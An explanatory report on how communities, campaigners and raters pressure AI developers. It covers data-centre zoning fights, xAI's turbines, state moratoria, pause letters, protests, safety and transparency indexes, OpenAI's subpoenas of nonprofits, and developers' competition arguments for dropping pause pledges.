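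Investigations are easier than legislation, because a committee's majority can usually issue subpoenas without Republican votes or the president's signature. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need to "plant new forests" to print all their subpoenas. Democrats haven't agreed on who should lead the investigations. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had left open the possibility of a special AI committee, but that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own authority.

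Democrats also gained six governorships and took over attorney general's offices in five states. In two of those states, Iowa and Kansas, the new attorneys general will have to decide whether to continue lawsuits against OpenAI that their Republican predecessors began.

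## Can local communities slow developers by refusing land and power?

A town council can refuse a data centre without waiting for Congress or a state legislature. Developers train and run their models in data centres, and each centre needs several approvals that residents can try to influence. The table lists the main approvals in the United States, although the details vary by state.

| What the site needs | Who usually decides | What residents can do |
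|---|---|---|
| Zoning that allows data centres | City council or county board, advised by a planning commission | Speak at hearings, sue, vote members out |
| Water | Local utility or water district | Attend board meetings |
| A grid connection | Utility, grid operator, state regulators | Object when regulators set rates and rules |
| Air permits for generators on the site | State or local environmental agency | Comment, appeal, sue under the Clean Air Act |
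| Tax relief | City, county or state | Speak at hearings, lobby against it |

Even a temporary refusal can be costly. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, writes that a 12-month delay can feel like "a financial eternity" in this industry. But the applicant is often a property company preparing a site for someone else, so a frontier developer may lose only one of several sites it could have used.

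### How Peculiar refused a data centre

Peculiar, Missouri, is a town of about 6,000 people south of Kansas City. In January 2024 its mayor, Doug Stark, announced plans for a technology park on 504 acres. The company behind it, Diode Ventures, planned to spend $1.5 billion on up to seven buildings, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Peculiar officials in Missouri remove data centers from ordinance*. To allow the project, the city added data centres to the uses permitted on light industrial land.

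Residents had little information to judge the plan by. The city administrator, Mickey Ary, confirmed at a public meeting that August that he and Stark had signed confidentiality agreements with Diode. Nobody told residents which company would use the buildings, and Ary said he didn't know, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by the Press Herald. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, since landowners may raise their prices if they hear that a rich buyer is interested. But officials who have signed such agreements can't answer basic questions. Wendy Reigel, who helped stop a data centre in Chesterton, Indiana, said opponents often find out about a project only days before the hearing.

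Chad Buck, a housebuilder in Peculiar, gathered evidence for the opponents by travelling with neighbours to Nebraska to see data centres run by Google and Meta. He shared pictures in a Facebook group that grew to nearly 1,000 members. Reigel sent the opponents 200 yard signs she no longer needed in Indiana.

The aldermen, who form the town's elected council, voted unanimously in August to stop accepting or reviewing data centre plans for 100 days, as Bassett reports in *Peculiar places 100-day moratorium on data centers*. In October the planning commission split 3–3 over whether to remove data centres from the permitted uses, which left the aldermen without a recommendation. *Peculiar unanimously kills data center*, also by Bassett, reports that the aldermen voted unanimously to remove data centres after 13 people had spoken against the project. Two aldermen said city staff had misled them,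 and one of the two said staff had compared data centres to computer manufacturing and left out how much water and power they use.

Residents almost certainly changed this decision. The city had already put the opposite policy into its zoning code, and Stark complained that the aldermen "felt the pressure from this boisterous and ill-informed group", according to Ledonne in *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*. Stark thought the project could have brought hundreds of millions of dollars to the city, its schools and other local services.

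It is much less clear that residents influenced an AI developer. Pi and colleagues cite blocked data centres in Missouri and Indiana as prominent examples of people contesting AI, but nobody had named the company that would use the buildings in Peculiar, Missouri. Diode was also developing several other campuses around Kansas City.

Officials in St. Charles, another Missouri city, had also signed confidentiality agreements, and the secrecy caused anger. The developer withdrew in August 2025, before the council could vote (KCUR, 2025), and the city then banned new data centres for a year. In Festus, Missouri, the council approved a $6 billion project. Voters then removed four of the council's eight members and residents sued to undo the approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Small Missouri town ousts half its city council*. Removing the members was a warning to politicians elsewhere, but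 it didn't in itself cancel the project.

### xAI's gas turbines

A developer that can't get enough electricity from the grid can bring its own generators, as xAI did in Memphis, Tennessee. It ran up to 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first data centre there. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said the turbines had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The local health department approved the permits in July 2025, although more than 1,000 people had submitted comments asking for protection, according to a campaigner quoted in Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk Obtains Permit to Spew Pollution*.

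For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines about a mile across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told the company it needed no air permits, because turbines mounted on trailers were "mobile" and "temporary". The NAACP sued under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce it. There were at least 27 turbines when the NAACP sued and 69 by the autumn.

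| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | NAACP | Sued xAI for running the turbines without permits |
| Late July | xAI and the Mississippi regulator | Agreed that xAI would remove all 69 temporary turbines |
| 10 August | The regulator | Cited xAI for starting construction nearby without permits to control polluted rainwater |
| 19 October | Judge Debra Brown | Refused the US Justice Department's request to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit |
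| 30 October | Judge Brown | Ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and let the lawsuit continue |
| November | Mississippi's permit board | Upheld its approval of 41 permanent turbines |
| 30 November | US government | Asked for permission to appeal against Brown's refusal to dismiss |

xAI may have given up very little by agreeing to remove its temporary turbines, although the agreement, which Nguyen (2026) describes in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*, looks like the residents' largest gain. The state lets temporary turbines run for up to 12 months, and xAI had installed the first ones between August and December 2025, so their time was running out anyway. xAI was also preparing permanent turbines to replace them. When the permanent turbines were late, the regulator let the company run some of the temporary ones for another five months,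 according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

The permit board's decision, reported in Mississippi Free Press' *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026), gives xAI a lawful long-term source of power. Fines are unlikely to deter the company. It told investors that the penalty for the construction violations could reach $6.1 million, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, which is about 0.03% of the $20 billion it plans to spend on a data centre in Southaven. If building early saves even a few weeks, paying the fine may be cheaper than waiting.

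The lawsuit is a more serious threat. The NAACP wants a preliminary injunction to stop xAI from running the turbines without permits, but Brown had not ruled on it when she let the case proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The turbines on the site in April could supply at least 495 megawatts, so switching them off could interrupt work on xAI's Grok models. But the threat shrinks as xAI replaces the temporary turbines with permanent ones, and every month of litigation gives it more time to do so. The Mississippi regulator says Brown's ruling doesn't bind it because it isn't a party to the case.

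Meanwhile, people living nearby breathe the exhaust. Researchers using a NASA satellite estimated that, since February, emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, had averaged about 19 times the level anticipated in the state permit (Myers, *Study*).

Local opponents also had to argue against the federal government. The Justice Department said the lawsuit threatened national security because the Pentagon uses Grok in military operations. Brown did not consider this concern relevant, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

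### How much have communities blocked?

There is no official count of refused data centres, so researchers assemble their own. Heatmap Pro, the research service of a climate news site, reviewed press reports, public records and company announcements. It found at least 25 US projects that companies cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, with a combined demand of at least 4.7 gigawatts. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, or enough for about 750,000 homes.)

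Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of data centre projects that communities had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was for blocked projects. The rest was for delayed projects, which may still open. Neither count covers the opposition seen in 2026.

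The amount blocked is small compared with what companies want to build. Getlen gives figures from the research company Cleanview for three states:

| State | Operating | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 17.4 gigawatts | 36.4 gigawatts |
| Texas | 7.0 gigawatts | 98.6 gigawatts |
| New York | 0.2 gigawatts | 9.8 gigawatts |

The 4.7 gigawatts cancelled nationwide in 2025 equal about 3% of the capacity planned in these three states. But many planned data centres will never open, because companies often apply in several places at once. If builders completed only a tenth of the plans in the table, the cancelled capacity would equal about a third of what they built. That comparison probably overstates the effect, since some of the cancelled projects would have failed anyway.

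### Statewide pauses

By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Some of these efforts have met legal challenges. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a pause after a state senator said they had no power to impose it and threatened legal action, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Several other places have withdrawn or replaced their moratoria after developers sued, according to Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation*.

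Statewide bans are rarer. Data Center Watch counted 14 legislatures with bills to restrict data centres (*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban in April, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide data centre moratorium on 14 July. For up to a year, the state will not issue discretionary environmental permits for data centres that use 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already declared the application complete (Reuters, *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium*, 2026). The legislature had passed a stricter bill that would cover data centres above 20 megawatts, which was on its way to Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

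A pause in Texas could affect ten times as much planned capacity. In August, Governor Greg Abbott effectively suspended new connections between data centres and the state's grid. A pause on connections doesn't affect data centres that run entirely on their own power. In September, he also halted emissions permits and other approvals, which those sites need, while the grid operator gathered information about data centres' effects on local communities.

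The state resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November, more than three weeks before the operator's reports were due, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely received first permit for a data center in Texas*. It soon issued three air permits, including one for a gas power plant at SpaceX's planned $24 billion computing complex, according to Jagran's *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम*. That gives SpaceX a chance to start building before Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on pausing new data centres, becomes governor in January. Starbase's commissioners must still decide on tax relief for the complex, but this is unlikely to be much of an obstacle because most of the small city's residents are SpaceX employees and their families.

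### Do developers just build elsewhere?

Companies in the industry say that if one state restricts data centres, projects will move to others. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that New York's moratorium would push investment into other states. The head of ERock, which supplies generators, expects Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia to compete for projects if Texas becomes stricter. Both companies have an interest in discouraging restrictions, but some states have strong reasons to compete. A research body of Virginia's legislature estimates that data centres contribute 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy, though it also expects them to make electricity more expensive.

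Opponents can follow a company to its next site. The developer that withdrew from Chesterton also dropped a proposal in nearby Burns Harbor, where Reigel had gone to campaign. If enough towns refuse, companies may have to accept remote sites with worse connections, which would slow them down even if they could always build somewhere.

Developers can also avoid the grid. Cleanview counted 59 planned US data centres that would generate their own power, with a total capacity of 90 gigawatts, about as much as all of Texas has ever used at once. In one project, Chevron will supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts from a gas plant that needs no grid connection. Utilities have less control over these sites, but the sites still need air permits and fuel, and Microsoft won't receive its first power until 2028.

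Developers can offer money as well. In early 2026, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised that their data centres would not raise other customers' electricity bills. Texas law requires large users to pay most of the cost of the grid upgrades they need and to disconnect in an emergency. New York's bill would also provide benefits for communities that host data centres. These measures help residents, who might otherwise pay for power lines built to serve data centres.

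Local refusals don't make an AI model any safer. Residents mostly object to data centres because of bills, water use and noise. A developer can satisfy these objections by paying for the power lines and building farther from houses, without changing how it tests its models. A planning board can't easily demand changes to testing, because zoning decisions are supposed to concern the use of land. A board that refused a permit until a developer accepted outside safety tests would probably lose in court.

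In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. The bill would give developers that want to build a reason to support safety legislation. A town cannot offer them a similar deal, but its refusal to provide land or power may still appeal to people who want AI development to slow down, whatever their reason.

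## What do protests, open letters and published ratings achieve?

People who sign open letters, protest or publish safety ratings usually control nothing a developer needs, so they have to influence people who do, such as customers, employees and legislators. An open letter shows how many people share a concern and who they are. A protest attracts attention and sometimes disrupts the company's work. A rating lets people compare developers.

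### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers didn't stop. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

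No developer paused. That April, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 at the time, but he didn't present this as a concession, and he also criticised the letter. Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared, and signing it didn't require him to give up or commit to anything.

When the six months were up, the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute, pointed to political results in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023): the EU had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had convened emergency meetings. But politicians would probably have paid more attention to AI anyway, because ChatGPT was already famous and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only eight days before the letter.

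The letter more plausibly changed what people were willing to say. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, discussed this aim in MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023). An engineer who worries about AI may keep quiet if she expects her colleagues to think her eccentric. She risks less by speaking once she knows that they, too, have seen a thousand experts sign a letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to get a pause but had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI. Nobody can say how much of that change would have happened without the letter.

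### The statement on superintelligence

FLI's next major letter, published in October 2025, went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms all humans at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the letter, described this as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*.

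The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* drew unusually varied signatories. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 at the launch, including Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The statement's website later listed 71,390 signatures. The variety of signatories makes it harder to dismiss the demand as the view of one party or profession. But the statement doesn't define consensus or public buy-in, so a developer and its critics could disagree about whether either had been reached.

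By the middle of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that all these offers depend on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. None of the companies offered to pause before the others. Their leaders also had newer reasons for concern, since Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. These statements of support are therefore weak evidence that the letters persuaded company leaders.

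### Marches, hunger strikes and blockades

PauseAI, an international group that campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, held its then-largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. A small protest may still be useful, since the effect King found on share prices came from press coverage, not crowd size. But PauseAI's main argument may be hard to spread. In a March 2026 experiment by the Social Change Lab, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 on a scale where environmental harm scored 100.

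Some activists have gone on hunger strike to attract attention. Guido Reichstadter began fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 1 September 2025 and demanded that the company immediately stop what he called its "reckless actions". Days later, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, and Denys Sheremet began fasting outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi stopped on medical advice after fainting, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI* (2025).

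Trazzi's demand was much easier to meet than Reichstadter's, because he asked DeepMind to promise to halt development if other companies did the same. Hassabis came close to making that promise when he later supported a pause. However, there is no evidence that the hunger strike prompted him, and such a promise would not change how DeepMind develops its models unless other companies agreed to it too.

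Stop AI, which Reichstadter co-founded, uses civil disobedience. In February 2025 its members sat down at OpenAI's doors and demanded that the company close and that the government permanently ban artificial general intelligence. Police arrested three of them. OpenAI had not commented when KTVU published *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

Prosecution can be useful to Stop AI, because a trial gives its members a public forum to argue that AI is dangerous. In November 2025 an investigator from San Francisco's public defender's office served Altman, on stage at a theatre, with a subpoena to testify in a case against Stop AI protesters. Defendants in California can claim necessity if they broke the law to prevent an emergency, but they must show that they had no adequate legal alternative, which is difficult for people who could have lobbied, sued or voted.

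Anthropic's share sale drew another wave of protests in November 2026. Police arrested five people at the company's Manhattan offices on 9 November, days before the listing (Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*). Those protesters were mainly worried about financial risk. On the day trading began, about 30 people demonstrated outside the Nasdaq building in New York and about three dozen outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters (UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*). Police arrested several people in New York. In San Francisco, they arrested four Stop AI members who had blocked the headquarters entrance, then released them with citations (KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

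There are no reports that Anthropic changed anything in response. The New York protesters wanted different things, which made it hard for the company to know what would satisfy them. One arrested protester wanted a freeze on reckless AI development and no bailout for technology companies, according to Common Dreams' *‘Stop the Tech Oligarchs’*. Others objected to surveillance cameras, environmental damage and AI's links to immigration enforcement. Many of the San Francisco protesters were mainly addressing Congress. They hoped its newly elected members would regulate the industry, so they may have succeeded even if Anthropic changed nothing.

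### Does disruption hurt moderate groups?

Research suggests that disruptive protest can reduce support for the group that uses it but help its more moderate allies. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found in a series of experiments that extreme tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the movement using them. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) had about 2,800 people read about an animal rights or climate movement with a moderate and a radical group. Support for the moderate group rose when the radicals used disruptive tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

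A real campaign produced a similar result. Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became slightly more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The researchers couldn't assign people at random to hear about the protest, so something else may explain part of the link.

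AI campaigners may not benefit in the same way. The British public already knew Friends of the Earth, but far fewer people have heard of PauseAI. The benefit also depends on readers telling the groups apart. On listing day in San Francisco, the first rally featured the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and called for regulation, and Stop AI's blockade followed at noon. News reports covered both together, so a reader could easily take them for one protest.

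Omar Wasow's 2020 study of the American civil rights movement found that peaceful protests increased support for the Democrats in nearby counties, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans, probably by enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from a man previously associated with Stop AI, which said it was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Nobody has measured how these incidents affected public support, but they give developers a legitimate reason to keep protesters away from staff, and give opponents a way to portray peaceful campaigners as dangerous.

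### Grading developers on safety

FLI also publishes the AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts, each covering the areas they knew best, then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0) and decided for themselves how to weigh the evidence. A company's score for an area is the average of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six areas.

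The table shows the companies that appeared in every edition. The scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the July and December editions of 2025, and the 2026 report.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
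| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

Scores rose for a year and then slipped. The best overall grade is still a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for preparing for existential risks in 2026. Changes in scores between editions are only a rough guide to companies' conduct, because FLI has changed some of the headings and reviewers. Companies that answer the survey can also supply evidence that isn't public. In 2026, for the first time, xAI didn't answer it, which may explain part of the drop in its score.

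Even a real improvement could have causes other than the ratings. Five developers published or updated their safety frameworks before the 2026 edition, but FLI itself notes that they were approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. Despite poor grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

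FLI is not neutral. It organised both open letters, and its index considers whether a company endorsed the superintelligence statement and answered FLI's own survey. Outside reviewers decide the grades, but some of them are also campaigners. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated could reasonably disagree with their standards and still use the evidence FLI has collected.

### Scoring transparency

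Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, which is easier to check than whether they are safe. It has 100 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as training data, computing power and how people use the finished model. A company gets a point for each adequate disclosure and can dispute its score before publication.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
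| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average | 37 | 58 | 40 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

The 2024 increase is good evidence that ratings can get companies to disclose information. That year the researchers asked companies to write transparency reports, rather than relying only on what the companies had already published. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports that companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 questions. Some of this information would probably have stayed private if nobody had asked.

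The later fall is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* cautions that the researchers changed the questions in 2025, so some companies may have lost points without becoming more secretive. But others did stop disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

Wan and colleagues also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle, and suggest that large developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. IBM, which scored 95, sells mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions about how a supplier made its model. A ranking is more likely to change conduct if buyers use it to choose a supplier or legislators write its criteria into law. Wan and colleagues say that the 2023 index contributed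 to the EU AI Act's transparency requirements.

### Google's late safety report

In 2025 PauseAI made a much narrower demand than a pause. At an AI summit in Seoul the year before, Google had promised to be open about how it assessed its models' risks. But when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it didn't publish a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It published a short one about three weeks later and fuller information after that.

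Dozens of PauseAI supporters staged a mock trial outside DeepMind's London office in June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed the group's letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. They asked Google to say when it would publish safety reports for future models and which outside organisations had tested them. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

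The campaigners could prove the delay by comparing two dates, and didn't have to persuade anyone that AI might cause extinction. Google could also grant the request easily, since it was already writing the reports. Its best defence was that the Seoul promise set no deadline and allowed companies to withhold some sensitive information. It had also called the March release experimental, although the public could use the model.

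Google published a model card and a separate safety report when it released Gemini 3 Pro that November. The campaign may have helped, but California had passed a law in September that would soon require such reports at release, and Google had signed the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The campaign is therefore a good example of making an achievable demand, but it isn't clear evidence that the pressure changed what Google did.

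### Could AI campaigners copy the animal-welfare movement?

The Midas Project, a watchdog group founded in 2024, has tried to make such demands of AI companies systematically, using the method of animal-welfare groups. Full-time staff at a group such as The Humane League choose one food company and privately ask it for one change, such as ending purchases of eggs from caged hens by a certain date. If the company refuses, the staff add pressure in stages, from emails and social media posts to advertisements and protests outside its restaurants. They stop when it signs a pledge, and then approach a competitor.

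The method has worked well for eggs. Campaigners have won more than 2,000 cage-free pledges worldwide, and the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups involved, reports that companies have kept about nine in ten of those that have come due. That is the campaigners' own count, and some large companies have backed out. The American supermarket chain Kroger replaced its goal of selling only cage-free eggs by 2025 with a target of about 70% by 2030. Still, the share of American hens kept without cages rose from roughly a tenth in the mid-2010s to about 40% in 2024, partly because several states banned the sale of eggs from caged hens. Companies have a much worse record on pledges to use slower-growing breeds of chicken, which cost more to raise.

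The same difference in cost would limit the method in AI. Suppose managers see a 10% chance that a campaign will cost their company $20 million, and expect a concession to avert 80% of that loss. Conceding would save an expected $1.6 million, which would justify publishing a safety report that costs $1 million but not delaying a model that earns billions.

AI developers are also harder targets in other ways. Animal-welfare groups can approach hundreds of food companies, starting with the easiest and using each success to press the next. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and one that agrees to a costly safeguard may fear losing business to the rest. Outsiders can check a supermarket's egg purchases more easily than a developer's private tests. A pledge with a ten-year deadline can still help hens, but a developer may release several generations of models in that time.

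The comparison also suggests that AI campaigners could put pressure on developers' customers. The egg campaigners targeted restaurants and supermarkets in order to change the behavior of the farmers who supplied most of their eggs. AI campaigners could ask banks, universities and software companies to buy models only from developers that publish safety tests before release. There are thousands of such customers, many care about their reputation, and most can switch suppliers more easily than a developer can give up a model. The large customers that matter most to developers have shown little interest in such terms, but nobody has yet run a sustained campaign to make them demand these terms.

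## How do developers resist pressure, and do their concessions last?

Besides refusing its critics' demands, a developer can make legal demands of them. In August 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas to the Midas Project, which had been campaigning over the company's restructuring. At least six other non-profits that had criticised OpenAI also received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The six responses that Pi and colleagues found in disputes over AI don't include investigating critics.

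### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a nonprofit, as part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit. The group's only employee was its founder, Tyler Johnston, and it had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) describes two 15-page subpoenas, one for the group and one for Johnston. OpenAI sought the names of the group's donors, the date and amount of each donation, and everything the group had on OpenAI's governance.

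Encode, a non-profit with three employees, had worked on California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, then a bill called SB 53. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home during dinner. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. Several concerned Musk, but the seventh covered all documents about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI". Calvin says the legislature was still debating the bill at the time.

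Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were backing its opponents. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and Kwon called the subpoena "a routine step in litigation". He said lawyers start with broad requests and narrow them through negotiation. He also said OpenAI had commented on SB 53 without opposing it. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, because it had accused him in court of harassing the company.

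That reason doesn't explain the request about SB 53. Michael Page, a former litigator and OpenAI employee who had worked with some of the recipients, pointed out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding. He also named three recipients that had filed no brief in the case. Like Encode, all three had campaigned against the restructuring. Kwon replied that such groups had backed Musk's position and might have been coordinating with him, but by that standard OpenAI could have subpoenaed almost anyone who opposed its plans.

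There is no reported ruling on whether the non-profits had to comply. The court did become wary of how much OpenAI was requesting across the case. In August 2025 it said it was reconsidering an earlier decision in OpenAI's favour, "having seen the scope of the discovery". A magistrate judge then temporarily blocked further requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and Meta's possible part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

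Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never responded to Encode's objection. Kwon acknowledged that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered when the time for gathering evidence ended. OpenAI won the case anyway because the court held that Musk had sued too late, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026).

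The subpoenas burdened even recipients who handed over very little. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 bill would have been more than a quarter of the Midas Project's income the previous year. Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer refused, at least one because of the dispute. The group's research had drawn on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, who may be less willing to talk if the company can demand the records.

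The subpoenas didn't silence their recipients, who kept campaigning, and SB 53 became law. But the subpoenas may have discouraged other small groups from starting to campaign, much as an attack by an industry super PAC may discourage a legislator from writing an AI bill. Joshua Achiam, a manager at OpenAI, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". When OpenAI's exit agreements caused a scandal in 2024, the company gave way within a week, but this time Kwon defended its actions.

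### The argument from competition

Developers more often resist pressure by arguing that a concession would achieve nothing. They say that if one developer holds back a dangerous model, a rival will build a similar one a few months later. The careful developer will have lost revenue, researchers and influence over regulation, and the public will be no safer. The public may even be less safe, because a less careful company will be in the lead.

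Whether the more careful of two developers reduces risk by pausing depends partly on how likely its rival is to follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 2% if the more careful developer builds a powerful model first and 5% if the rival does. If the careful developer pauses alone, the risk rises from 2% to 5%. If both pause and use the time to improve their safeguards, it falls to 1%. Pausing then reduces the expected risk only if the rival is more than 75% likely to follow, since 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%.

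But competition may already have made the careful developer less careful. If the risk from its own model is 4%, it should pause even if the chance that the rival will follow is only a little above 25%. Outsiders can't observe any of these probabilities, and a developer has an interest in overrating both its own caution and its rivals' recklessness.

The Pentagon dispute supports the argument, since OpenAI agreed to supply the military within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic. The argument is much weaker for minor concessions, because no developer will lose the lead by publishing a safety report on time. OpenAI also paused some of its training twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals, which suggests that a leading developer can pause alone for a week or two without falling behind, though not necessarily for six months.

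If competition keeps developers from being careful, they should welcome rules that bind them all, but their record is mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's first frontier AI bill, which would have applied to all three. Calvin says OpenAI later asked Governor Newsom to waive SB 53's requirements for any company that does evaluation work with the federal government. A developer can reasonably oppose a badly written bill, but one that opposes every bill can't keep blaming competition for its lack of care.

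Developers have also written the argument from competition into their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* lists the conditions OpenAI set itself. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

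Anthropic gave up more. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It promised instead to publish risk reports and a roadmap for its safety work.

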